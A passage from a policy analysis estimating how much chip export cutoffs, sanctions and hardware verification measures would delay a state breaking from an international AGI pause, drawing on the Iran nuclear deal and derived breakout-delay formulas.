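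*Russian Oil Tracker* (Dodonov, Hilgenstock and colleagues, 2026) estimates that Russia earned $13.8 billion from oil exports in July 2026, more than four years into the war. About six weeks of that income would buy a million H100-equivalents at the price in the Supermicro smuggling case. Sanctions would have to cut a large oil exporter's income much further before money became the limit on its AGI project.

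A coalition could hurt an energy importer sooner by refusing to sell it fuel. But members of the International Energy Agency must hold oil stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports, and a government could ration electricity to keep its data centres running.

### Iran and the 2015 deal

Iran is the most encouraging large case for sanctions, because it eventually accepted strict limits on its nuclear programme. The main steps were:

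- **June and July 2010:** The United Nations and the United States tightened restrictions on Iran's banks and trade.
- **December 2011 and January 2012:** Washington passed a law to punish foreign banks that dealt with Iran's central bank, and the European Union agreed to stop buying Iranian oil.
- **March to July 2012:** SWIFT, the network that banks use to send payment messages, disconnected many Iranian banks, and the European oil embargo took full effect. Secret talks with American officials began in Oman.
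- **June 2013:** Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani, a comparative moderate, as president.
- **November 2013:** An interim deal froze much of the nuclear programme.
- **July 2015:** Iran and six world powers signed the final deal, which took effect in January 2016.

Counting from January 2012, the sanctions took 22 months to produce a freeze and three and a half years to produce the final deal. They did serious economic damage, and Iran's oil exports more than halved between 2011 and 2013. But the programme they were meant to stop kept growing, and over roughly the same period the number of installed centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) about doubled, to around 19,000.

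Whether the Iran sanctions count as a success depends on when they were assessed. Hufbauer graded them a marginal failure in 2014, while CNAS's *Five Key Conditions Associated with Successful Sanctions Outcomes* (2019) treats them as a success. Eric Lorber, in a reply to Hufbauer, points out that sabotage and cyberattacks were slowing Iran's nuclear programme while the sanctions were in force.

### Why the deal aimed for one year

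In nuclear policy, breakout time is the time a country would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. It leaves out the work of building the bomb itself, which could take many more months. In simple terms,

breakout time = enrichment work needed ÷ enrichment work the centrifuges do per year.

Enriching natural uranium into enough weapons-grade material for one bomb takes about 5,000 standard units of enrichment work. The deal let Iran enrich with 5,060 of its oldest centrifuges, which each do about 0.9 units a year, so the work would take about 13 months. Starting with uranium that was already enriched would be faster, so the deal also capped Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium at 300 kilograms, enough to save only about two months. That leaves about 11 months, close to the year that American officials promised. Before the deal, they had estimated that Iran would need two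 to three months.

The year was meant to give other governments time to detect a violation, agree on what to do, restore sanctions and, if all that failed, use force. Sanctions can be restored quickly, as UN sanctions were in 2025, when they returned 30 days after Britain, France and Germany started the deal's "snapback" procedure in August. But it had taken 22 months of sanctions to get even the interim freeze, so a year was probably too short for them to change Iran's mind again. The deal made sense largely because a year was plenty of time for an air strike.

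President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran kept to the limits for about another year, then began to exceed them by enriching uranium to higher levels, building up its stockpile and installing better centrifuges. In February 2023, the Pentagon official Colin Kahl told Congress that breakout time had fallen from about 12 months to about 12 days.

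Most of that drop came from Iran's stock of enriched uranium. By then it included uranium enriched to 60%, and raising that to the weapons-grade level of 90% takes only about 1% of the work needed to get there from natural uranium. The renewed sanctions badly damaged Iran's economy but didn't prevent any of this. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

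The most useful lesson from Iran is that an agreement can lengthen breakout time in advance, which is easier than making sanctions work faster. Limits on centrifuges and uranium lengthened Iran's breakout time, and caps on chip stocks could do something similar for AI. What a country has already accumulated matters in both cases, so one that leaves a joint AGI project late is in much the same position as one that already has uranium enriched to 60%.

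But enrichment is far easier to measure. Inspectors can count centrifuges and weigh uranium, and physics determines how much enrichment work a bomb requires. Nobody knows how much compute an AGI project needs, and better algorithms keep reducing the amount. Suppose a cap on chips gave a defector a breakout time of 12 months, and the compute needed then halved every eight months. If compute were the only limit, after two years the defector would need only six weeks with the same chips. Algorithms might improve more slowly during a pause, but the cap would still have to tighten over time to keep the breakout time at 12 months.

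Better designs speed up enrichment too. Iran's newer centrifuges enrich uranium several times as fast as its oldest ones, which is why the nuclear deal restricted research on them. But building better centrifuges still takes a factory and special materials, whereas a defector can run a better algorithm on the chips it already has. Enriched uranium is also easier to remove. Iran shipped most of its stock to Russia in 2015, but nobody can remove an idea that way or be sure that every copy of a model has been deleted.

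A country can still be punished after it builds its first nuclear bomb. North Korea tested one in 2006 and has been under heavy sanctions ever since. Transformative AI, however, might let its owner escape or defeat sanctions. In that case, sanctions that took four years to work would fail if the country built the AI sooner.

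## Comparing the two clocks: how much delay a cutoff buys

Unlike general sanctions, a chip cutoff slows an AGI project directly. The delay depends on how many more chips the defector needs, and a defector close to AGI needs very few.

### A formula for the delay

The delay is easiest to calculate for a defector that relies on its own research and copies nothing. Gan does not publish a formula for this delay, but one can be derived from the progress law in Gan's pause model. The formula and the delays below are new calculations that depend on that law's assumptions.

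In the law, the speed of progress is research productivity, φ(F), times research capacity, which is research compute raised to the power ε. Dividing by φ(F) puts capability on one side and compute on the other:

speed of progress ÷ φ(F) = research capacity.

Adding up the left side from the defector's current capability to TED-AI gives the total research it still has to do. Better AI researchers reduce that total, but it depends only on the capability levels the defector has to pass through, so it is the same with or without a ban. The breakout time already includes the speed-up from better AI, and φ(F) cancels out of the comparison.

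Suppose the breakout would take T months with growing compute, and research capacity grows at the rate γ, which is ε times the growth rate of compute. Measured in months of work at the pace of the first day, the total is

(e^(γT) − 1) / γ.

Now suppose a cutoff stops the growth after a bite lag of L months. The defector then has T − L months of normal progress left, but its research capacity no longer rises, so the same work takes longer. The delay is

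D(T − L), where D(s) = (e^(γs) − 1)/γ − s.

This assumes that the other countries detect the defection and act on the first day. Any time they need for that adds to L.

With ε = 0.5 and compute doubling every six months, γ is about 0.058 a month. A 12-month breakout then contains 17.3 months of work at the starting pace. If compute stops growing on the first day, the defector needs all 17.3 months and finishes 5.3 months late. If compute stops growing after six months, the defector has done 7.2 of those 17.3 months of work and is working 41% faster than at the start. The remaining 10.1 months of work take 7.2 months at that pace, so it finishes 1.2 months late.

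| Breakout time without a cutoff | Delay if growth stops at once | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.3 months | None | None | None |
| 6 months | 1.2 | 0.3 | None | None |
| 12 months | 5.3 | 2.8 | 1.2 | None |
| 18 months | 13.7 | 8.9 | 5.3 | 1.2 |
| 24 months | 27.9 | 19.9 | 13.7 | 5.3 |

A cutoff causes more than three-quarters less delay if the defector has half as much time left before AGI when its compute stops growing. This is because the defector's compute stays close to what it would otherwise have had at first, and the shortfall becomes large only after a year or so. If a defector would otherwise reach AGI in 18 months, stopping its compute growth immediately instead of after six months adds more than eight months to the delay.

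### How much the assumptions matter

The most uncertain inputs are ε and the growth of compute. For a 12-month breakout and an immediate freeze, the delay of 5.3 months changes as follows:

- If compute doubles every nine months instead of six, the delay is 3.3 months, because the defector loses less growth. World sales of AI compute have been growing at about this rate.
- If ε is 0.25, so that research depends less on compute, the delay is 2.3 months.
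- If ε is 1, so that doubling the compute doubles the pace, the delay is 14 months.

Parrack's estimate for American and Chinese labs supports an ε of about 0.5, but the exponent might rise during takeoff. Automated researchers, unlike human ones, need a data centre to think, so a project that has replaced its people with AI may depend more heavily on chips. In that case, φ(F) would still cancel out, but the delay would be longer than in the table.

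*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* implies that a cutoff would delay long breakouts much more. In its model, algorithms improve more and more slowly on a fixed stock of chips. The paper applies the model to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Under those projections, AI reaches 50% reliability on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, and reaches 80% reliability seven years later than on the simple trend.

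To test part of its model, the paper compares different sizes of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families of open AI models. Within each family, the algorithms are the same and only the compute varies. The length of task an AI model can handle rises fairly steadily with compute, though it levels off a little for the largest ones, and the paper does not treat the result as decisive. Even if the paper's model is right, the effect it describes helps a coalition less against a short breakout, because algorithmic progress takes months to adjust to a change in compute growth, and by then the defector may have finished.

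### Moving chips from customers to research

A defector cut off from new chips can still give its researchers more by taking chips from customers. In Gan's model, a lab at full speed uses half its compute for capability research. Raising that share to 90% multiplies research compute by 1.8 and the pace of research by 1.34. In the 12-month case, the 17.3 months of work then take 12.9 months, so the defector finishes less than a month late.

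But a government in a hurry could have done the same without a ban and finished in 9.6 months, so the ban still slows it by 3.3 months. However, a coalition that expected a 12-month breakout and counted on the ban to add 5.3 months would gain less than one extra month.

Diverting chips deprives companies and public services of AI they depend on. A government that expects a decisive advantage within a year would probably accept that. Over a three-year breakout, the lost income and public anger could become serious.

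### Taking away chips the defector already has

Late in a breakout, only removing chips makes much difference. Suppose a defector has six months to go when its compute stops growing. If it keeps all its chips, it needs 7.2 months. If it also loses some, the remaining time is

(e^(γs) − 1) / (γ × r^ε),

where s is the time it had left and r is the share of its chips that it keeps. Losing half leaves 10.1 months of work, and losing 90% leaves 22.7 months.

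The square-root rule reduces the effect of these losses. A coalition that could disable only a tenth of the stock would add less than half a month of delay. Ending foreign rentals is one way to take chips away, but chips on the defector's own soil are much harder to reach.

### What the others can do with the delay

If one member breaks the pause, the others can also restart their own research, and a cutoff gives them more time to decide whether to do so. Suppose the defector and the remaining coalition start with the same capability and compute, and each has 12 months of work left. Without a cutoff, the coalition has to restart on the same day as the defector to finish at the same time.

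If the cutoff freezes the defector's compute immediately, the coalition can stay paused for 9.4 months and still reach AGI at the same time as the defector. This is longer than the 5.3 months by which the cutoff delays the defector, because the coalition's own compute keeps growing during the pause. If the cutoff takes six months to work, the coalition can wait only 2.3 months. With an 18-month breakout and an immediate freeze, it can wait more than two years.

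The delay is probably the strongest argument for a cutoff that cannot stop a defector outright. Nine months might be enough to negotiate the defector's return or find its data centres. But the coalition has to keep its own chips ready and ultimately be willing to race, even though the agreement was supposed to prevent a race.

### Why copying softens the effect

A defector that starts behind can copy, and that makes its chip supply less important. Gan compares several ways to slow a follower that would need 12 months to catch up with a halted leader:

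| Change to the follower | Extra catch-up time |
|---|---|
| Growth of research capacity halved | 1.3 months |
| Speed of its own research cut by 25% | 1.5 months |
| Rate of diffusion halved | 2.9 months |

Halving the growth has a small effect because diffusion supplies about four-fifths of the follower's progress at the start, and slower growth doesn't change the initial speed of the follower's own research. By the delay formula, the same halving would add two months to a 12-month breakout without copying. Stopping growth altogether would add about three months to the follower's catch-up time, based on Gan's published parameters, compared with 5.3 months to the breakout of the defector that copies nothing.

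Gan also estimates how much the extra time reduces the risk of catastrophe if the leader uses it for safety research. A leader that pauses for as long as it can stay ahead faces a 29% risk in the baseline scenario. Halving the follower's research growth reduces this to 24%, and halving diffusion reduces it to 18%. These risks are illustrative, and Gan does not model what either policy would cost.

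For very small changes, the two policies are about equally useful. Cutting either the follower's own research or diffusion by 10% adds about 0.6 months. So Gan's result does not mean that secrecy always beats chip controls. The result also covers only the time to catch up, not the rest of the breakout.

A shortage of chips could also reduce copying. Anthropic argues that Chinese labs need a minimum amount of compute to distil American models effectively.

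### A large state with its own chip factories

The delay formula assumes that all growth stops on one date. A real defector would lose some chips immediately and keep receiving others, so the calculation has to treat the evidence on each supply channel separately. A large state and a smaller member of a joint project would be in very different positions.

| Channel | Large state with its own factories | Smaller member that rents most of its compute |
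|---|---|---|
| Chips in transit or not yet installed | Usable compute may rise for several months | A few weeks of deliveries |
| Stockpiles | A year of double buying replaces about six months of growth | Probably small, because it has less money |
| Smuggling | An established trade, up to 40,000 H100-equivalents a month | Little for about six months |
| Rented chips | Loses about a third of its compute within days, or after 90 days under the American rule | Loses most of its compute on the same schedule |
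| Domestic chips | About 500,000 H100-equivalents a year | None |

At the end of 2025, China had about 2.8 million H100-equivalents by ChinaTalk's count, 1.8 million of them at home. In a tight cutoff, a state with the same chips would lose every foreign rental on the first day and could add only what its own factories make with domestic memory.

In a leaky cutoff, the defector still loses the rentals but brings in the 600,000 H200s reportedly stored in Hong Kong. It also smuggles chips at the 2025 rate that Epoch AI estimates, and its factories make 880,000 H100-equivalents a year. The factories can make that many only if foreign memory keeps arriving. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its old stockpile of that memory in 2026, so a defector in 2027 would have to smuggle in more.

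| Breakout time without a cutoff | Delay in a tight cutoff | Delay in a leaky cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.5 months | 1.2 months |
| 12 months | 7.5 | 4.0 |
| 18 months | 15.6 | 8.9 |

A tight cutoff delays the state more than a freeze on its compute growth because it removes rented chips as well as future ones. Under a leaky cutoff, new supply replaces the lost rentals within about four months, leaving the state better off than under a freeze.

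These delays are probably too long for China. They were calculated as if its compute would otherwise have doubled every six months, but Epoch AI finds that Chinese companies' share of the world's AI compute has been falling. With a doubling time of nine months, the delays in the 12-month case fall to 5.4 months for a tight cutoff and 2.3 months for a leaky one.

The calculation also assumes that the AGI project uses the same share of the country's chips throughout. If the state raised that share from 50% to 90%, it would finish the 12-month breakout in a little under 15 months, even under a tight cutoff.

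Pooling could help it even more. Suppose the project starts with 700,000 H100-equivalents, a quarter of the country's compute, all of them at home. It can keep doubling its compute every six months for about eight months by taking over other chips already in the country. A 12-month breakout would then finish only about half a month late. A large state's own commercial data centres may be a better reserve than stockpiled servers.

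### A smaller member that rents

A member without chip factories is much more exposed to a cutoff. Suppose it uses 200,000 H100-equivalents, rents 80% of them abroad, and has a copy of the joint project's best model. Its hosts might disconnect it immediately or give it notice, like the 90 days in the American rule of November 2026. The right-hand column below assumes the member's compute keeps growing normally during the notice period.

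| Breakout time without a cutoff | Delay if hosts disconnect it at once | Delay after 90 days' notice |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 10.0 months | 4.3 months |
| 12 months | 26.7 | 17.4 |
| 18 months | 52.8 | 38.4 |

A cutoff would probably defeat such a member unless it had only a few months of work left. But three months' notice shortens the delay in the six-month case by more than half.

The Business Times reported Moonshot's forecast that its release cycle would become twice as long, which provides a rough check on these figures. With lost growth included, the formula matches that forecast if about 64% of Moonshot's compute is abroad. The square-root rule alone would put the share at three-quarters. Moonshot's actual share isn't public.

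Smuggling matters more to a small country because it has fewer chips to begin with. After losing its rentals, this member would have only 40,000 H100-equivalents. If it began smuggling after half a year at China's 2024 rate, about 13,000 a month, it would finish the 12-month breakout in about 23 months instead of 39. But a small country would have fewer buyers among whom to hide its purchases, and its neighbours could watch its imports more closely.

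A country with so little compute is also unlikely to break out in 12 months. To do so, it would have to leave the joint project late in takeoff, when the project had already done most of the work. If it left earlier, its shortage of chips would make its breakout slow even without punishment.

### Too late if AGI is near, worn away if it is far

Many arguments about chip controls depend on when powerful AI will arrive. The International Center for Law & Economics (2025) calls this the fundamental question and contrasts arrival in two or three years with arrival in a decade or more. It warns that controls could be counterproductive over the longer period because they would speed up China's technological independence.

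Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) makes a similar case for selling China more chips. It accepts that a blockade might make sense if superintelligence were close, since even a few years' delay could give American companies a permanent lead. But it argues that without a clear path to superintelligence, the controls shut American suppliers out of a huge market and leave its customers to increasingly capable Chinese chipmakers.

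Brookings based its conclusion on a February 2026 judgment that AI progress had reached a plateau. In April, Anthropic released Mythos Preview to selected partners. Anthropic reports that Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. The Brookings argument still holds if progress has plateaued, but the evidence now points against a plateau.

Jake Sullivan, a former US national security adviser, and Tal Feldman also tie chip controls to the speed of AI progress. In an article that Brookings discusses, they argue that if superintelligence is achievable, a rival could not copy it quickly, and Washington should tighten controls on every layer of the chip supply chain "to the limits of enforceability". Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028 and wants governments to close loopholes now, because the chance to secure a long lead may not last. In its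 favourable scenario, China does not match the best American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030.

*Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think* argues against the case for controls in two scenarios. If AI takes off soon, it is too late to change who has the chips, because new factories take years to build. If AI develops gradually, the countries that use it best will benefit most, wherever the chips are. But the essay is mainly about building factories, and its author later conceded that export controls probably do matter.

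A commenter on the essay who works on chip policy objects to treating timelines as simply short or long, because China might catch up in chipmaking after 2035 but controls could matter a great deal before then. Another commenter, Erich Grunewald, points out that designing a chip takes about two years and building a factory two to four, so decisions made now can still change how much compute each country has in five or six years.

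The delay formula supports the claim that a cutoff can come too late. A defector with six months of work left before AGI is delayed by only 1.2 months, even if its compute stops growing immediately. But a country that defected in 2027 with two years of work left would be delayed by more than a year, even if the cutoff took six months to take effect.

The claim that controls weaken over time is also partly right. For a four-year breakout, the formula gives a delay of more than 17 years, which is unrealistic because no large state would go that long without learning to make more chips. If domestic and smuggled chips instead let the defector's compute double every year, rather than every six months, the breakout takes just over six years. The ban still delays it by about two years, even after losing most of its force.

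A cutoff is therefore most useful against breakouts that would take roughly one to four years and begin before the defector has a large chip industry. China might not have one until the early 2030s, or later if the equipment controls hold. The worst case for a coalition is that AGI is still close but unfinished in 2040, and a member leaves with six months of work remaining and a full set of modern chip factories at home. A ban on foreign chips would then take effect too late, and would matter little to a country that makes its own.

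Nobody can be sure in advance how long a breakout will take. CSIS warns against short-term thinking because the timeline for advanced AI is uncertain. Gan notes that the AI Futures Project's model gives forecasts of the time from the Automated Coder to TED-AI with medians of 9 to 18 months, but 90th percentiles of 3.6 to 15.5 years. An immediate freeze would delay a nine-month breakout by less than three months. It would delay one that would otherwise take 3.6 years by nearly two years, even if other chips replaced half of the lost growth.

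That uncertainty should make a cautious government more reluctant to defect. But the governments most likely to defect are those that expect to succeed quickly, and they have the least reason to fear a cutoff.

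## Measures that reach chips already installed

Losing the chips it already runs would matter to a government that expects to reach AGI within months, even though it could ignore a ban on new ones. Several proposals would let other countries monitor, shut down or destroy those chips. They only work if governments put them in place before anyone defects, and most would take years to set up.

### How fast a new feature spreads

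Some of the proposals need a feature that chipmakers would build into new chips. Chips already sold would lack it, so its reach depends on how fast new chips outnumber old ones. If sales of AI compute keep growing 2.5-fold a year, as Epoch AI finds, the share of the world's compute with the feature after t years is

share = 1 − 2.5^(−t).

The table compares this with a case in which sales stop growing on the day the feature arrives. Both columns assume that every new chip has the feature and no old chip wears out.

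| Years after launch | Share of compute if sales keep growing | Share if sales stay flat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 48% |
| 2 | 84% | 65% |
| 3 | 94% | 73% |

These percentages understate the problem because, as Scher and colleagues point out, the danger comes from the number of unmonitored chips, however small their share. The world had around 20 million H100-equivalents in May 2026. Even if 10% failed every year, nearly 12 million would still work five years later, about seven times what OpenAI used at the end of 2025. Any plan based on new chips therefore needs a separate arrangement for those already installed.

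### Declared sites and caps

The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute applies the same rules to old and new chips. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at 40% of their maximum speed, they would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations, the size above which the treaty bans a training run. They would reach 10^22, above which a run needs approval, in 18 days.

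Members would first have to find the existing chips. Scher and colleagues would combine sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity use, surprise inspections and whistleblowers.

The AI Futures Project's figure of 98.5% for the share of chips such a search would find may be optimistic, because smugglers have already moved many chips. The remaining 1.5% of the May 2026 stock would be 300,000 H100-equivalents, so to reach 98.5%, inspectors would have to find more than half of the 660,000 that Epoch AI thinks smugglers had brought into China.

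Astral Codex Ten says the technology to monitor data centres under Plan A would take one to two years to prepare. Scher and colleagues would start with on-site inspectors, which could be quicker. The Iran deal took six months from signature to implementation, but it covered far fewer sites.

Monitoring shows the other members what is happening, but a government that expels the inspectors still has all its chips. Scher and colleagues discuss the objection that allowing AI chips under a treaty leaves breakout time too short. If members dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues chose to allow chips so that safe uses of AI could continue, and are optimistic that good verification and the will to enforce the treaty would be enough.

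A cap on each country's total compute would be a compromise between these versions, and it would work without any lag. In Gan's model, a country that defects two years into a pause between equals needs only 6.5 months to reach TED-AI, because its data centres kept growing during the pause. Freezing its compute on the day it defects raises that only to about eight months. If a cap had held its compute at the original level, the same freeze would raise it to 32 months. This assumes that algorithms don't improve during the pause, so a real cap would probably delay the country less.

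### Data centres that other countries can reach

A second approach is to locate members' chips in other countries. If a member's data centre is in a third country, the host government can cut the power within hours, much as it could end a rental. This also works for chips already installed, because their owners can move them. But the new sites need buildings and electricity, and large data centres often take one to two years to build. If members put only their new chips abroad, about 60% of their compute would be there after a year of normal growth.

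Plan A includes a limited version of this. According to Astral Codex Ten, the United States and China would move nearly all chips to licensed sites, called "whitesites", which the other side could audit. Other countries would follow the rules in return for benefits that include data centres on their territory. However, a host country might side with the defector or keep the chips. The United States, with about 72% of the world's AI compute, also has little reason to send most of it abroad.

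Plan A also describes a more drastic measure, in which the world intentionally enters what the AI Futures Project calls "a regime of mutually assured compute destruction". Each side could destroy the other's data centres if the deal collapsed. The name adapts mutually assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither superpower would attack because neither could survive the retaliation.

Missile strikes could destroy every chip at a known site, whatever its age, within hours or days of leaders deciding to act. Preparing for this would take about as long as finding the chips and gathering them at those sites, since both countries already have suitable missiles. If only a hidden 1.5% of the chips survived, the defector's research would run at about 12% of its former pace under the square-root rule.

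One objection to bombing another country's data centres is that it would be an act of war. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with when its enrichment sites were struck in 2025, but China and the United States both have them. Either country's leader might reasonably doubt that the other country would risk nuclear war over a suspected training run, and a defector close to AGI might continue despite the threat.

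Placing the sites far from cities or in third countries, with few people inside, could reduce the danger. The parties could also agree beforehand on what counts as a violation, or install jointly controlled devices that can disable the equipment without a missile strike. None of these measures removes the risk that one side destroys trillions of dollars' worth of equipment over a false alarm.

Governments have agreed to stay vulnerable to each other before. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against each other's missiles. The treaty lasted 30 years, until the United States left by giving six months' notice, which was all the treaty required. A country that left a similar agreement on AI could reach AGI within such a notice period.

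### Chips that stop without a licence

A disabling mechanism can also be part of the chip. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a small "guarantee processor" attached to each AI chip inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor can give inspectors reliable information about how the owner has used the chip and block uses that break agreed rules.

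Such a processor can enforce a licence that expires. An international body signs a digital licence for each chip, valid for, say, 30 days. The processor checks the signature and counts down to the expiry date. If no new licence arrives in time, the chip stops or slows down. Disconnecting the chip from the internet doesn't help a defector, because it also keeps new licences from arriving.

The bite lag then depends on the length of the licence. If renewals are spread evenly over a term of L days, the share of chips still running t days after the body stops renewing is

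share running = 1 − t / L.

With 30-day licences, half the chips stop within 15 days and the rest by day 30. A defector that renewed every licence just before it was caught would keep its chips running for the full 30 days. Shorter licences stop chips sooner, but they make an accidental failure of the licensing system more dangerous for everyone.

A fixed rule in the hardware does not depend on anyone deciding to withhold a licence. For example, it could block the chip from training runs above an agreed size, and the limit would apply from the moment of defection. A fixed rule would also be less open to political abuse than a licence.

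The weakness of both designs is that they would take a long time to spread. Very few existing chips could have a reliable version of either. Aarne and Petrie expect a first standard to use the security features that chips already have, but warn that manufacturers did not design those features to resist governments. Scher and colleagues add that owners could decline to install an update. If designing a new chip takes about two years, a decision in early 2027 would put the first chips on sale in early 2029. 60% of the world's compute would have the feature in early 2030, well after mid-2028, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder.

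A defector would also possess the chips and could try to remove the mechanism. If it had 400,000 B200s, equivalent to a million H100s, and each took a technician an hour to modify, a thousand technicians could finish in about ten weeks. If the mechanism had a software flaw, they might unlock every chip in a day.

Members would therefore need to watch the factories too. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking apart a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. The chance of catching a batch of n sabotaged chips at a sampling rate p is

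1 − (1 − p)^n,

which is 63% for 1,000 chips and 95% for 3,000. Someone who wanted to train a large model on sabotaged chips would need many more than that, so sampling should catch them. Someone who only wanted to copy a model out of the protected system might need a single compromised chip, and sampling would almost certainly miss it.

### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

Location verification is much closer to use, but it does much less. In the usual design, trusted servers send a message to a chip and time the answer. Nothing travels faster than light, so

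distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2.

A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. A chip in Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a signal from a server there would take at least about 38 milliseconds to make the round trip. The chip's owner can make it seem further away by delaying its answer, but can't make it seem closer unless another device answers in its place.

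Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that NVIDIA's location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to identify the building or the person using the chip. Well-resourced adversaries might also be able to fake a location.

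Location checks could detect a smuggled chip within minutes, compared with months in the Supermicro case, but they don't stop the chip from working. A smuggler can disconnect it, and the seller then learns only that it has stopped responding. The checks could reduce future smuggling and show a coalition where a defector's chips were on the last day they responded. Once the chips stop responding, the checks don't make a cutoff any more effective.

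Nvidia already has a tool for this, called Fleet Intelligence. On 30 November 2026 it announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips would have to use it. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026). If they were all B200s, they would make up only about 1% of the world's compute. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement, and that the signed reports the tool relies on work only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. Older chips may still be within reach, since *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports a demonstration of delay-based verification on H100s.

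The Chip Security Act would make such checks compulsory for American chips abroad. The bill Senator Tom Cotton introduced in 2025 would have given exporters 180 days to add location verification, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*. The version a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year to impose a requirement. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" on-site audits would satisfy this version, so the law might not require any signal from the chip. Rehman also objects that owners could move chips before an inspection they expected.

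In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirement "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, later said Nvidia's staff had privately told him they could meet it. In November, Nvidia decided to require its own tool, which makes the association's position harder to defend.

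By early December 2026 the Act was close to passing. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, along with two other bills. One would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The other, the MATCH Act, would require companies such as ASML to get American permission before servicing restricted machines in China. Because chipmaking machines need regular service, this requirement is one of the few export controls that would affect equipment already installed.

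If the Act becomes law in December 2026, its location checks might not begin until December 2027. At the current growth rate, the world would have 2.5 times as much AI compute by then, and none of it would need a check until someone exported or transferred it. The Act also doesn't cover chips that stay in the United States or Huawei's chips.

### Kill switches and the H20 dispute

Technology companies have long objected that any mechanism for disabling chips would be a target for hackers. Anyone who stole the signing keys or found a flaw could shut down hospitals, banks and power companies that depend on AI, perhaps all on the same day. A chipmaker could also lose customers merely because they suspected its chips could be disabled.

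On 31 July 2025, shortly after the US government agreed to let Nvidia resume selling H20 chips to China, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the chip. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features but gave no technical evidence that the H20 had a backdoor. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches and wrote that they never should, because attackers would find and exploit them. He compared such features to the Clipper chip, an American encryption chip of the 1990s with built-in government access, which failed after researchers found flaws in it.

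In the post, Reber accepted optional software that customers control, and Fleet Intelligence began as a tool of that kind. It fits that description less well now that some customers have to use it. But the software reports where a chip is and doesn't switch the chip off, so Nvidia can still say it opposes kill switches.

In response to the commercial objection, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that location checks would help American companies sell more, because officials could approve more exports if they could see where the chips went. This is plausible for sales to friendly countries but less convincing for China, whose government was holding back H200s even without a tracking law. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) describes the Chinese government's opposition to the Act and its companion bills.

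For chips that can be disabled, the best reply is to make sure that no single country controls the mechanism. Aarne and Petrie propose several ways to do this:

- Countries could design the mechanism together and justify every choice to each other, which would make a hidden backdoor much harder to insert.
- Each rival bloc could build the tamper-resistant enclosure for the other's chips, so that both had a reason to make it strong.
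- Each device could contain two guarantee processors, one from each bloc, and lock if their outputs disagreed. The extra parts might raise the cost of security from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost.

Two processors would prevent either bloc from secretly unlocking its own chips. They would help less against sabotage, because a bloc could lock the other's chips by making its own processor give wrong answers. Aarne and Petrie recognise a similar danger if one bloc builds the licensing mechanism for another. Governments might tolerate this power in a deal based on mutual exposure, as long as both sides had it. A small country outside both blocs would have more reason to worry.

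### Accepting exposure before anyone defects

Sanctions require governments to act after a defection, when their companies are losing sales and the defector may be threatening them. Expiring licences make the cutoff the default, because the defector's chips stop working unless the other governments agree to renew the licences. In the earlier example, where detection and the decision took four months, a ban on new chips did not start to constrain the defector until month 16. With 30-day licences, the defector would lose its licensed chips by month five.

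The same arrangement could let one obstructive member shut down everybody's chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the chips revert to a baseline set of rules if members cannot agree on new ones. That would protect members against blackmail, but a defector could still use its chips for anything the baseline allowed.

Members that accept measures in advance have to keep paying for inspectors and extra hardware, and they risk exposing commercial and military secrets, even if nobody ever defects. A ban on sales is little burden until someone imposes it, which is probably why governments have so far preferred export controls.

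Before a defection, the United States and China might each let the other have an off switch in its data centres, though neither would be likely to accept one without getting one in return. A government that had already decided to defect would probably refuse, or try to exempt some of its chips, and either response would give the others an early warning. Once it had defected, it would have no reason to accept such a deal.

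The bargain also gets harder to apply over time. At the present growth rate, each year of delay multiplies the number of chips without any of these features by 2.5.
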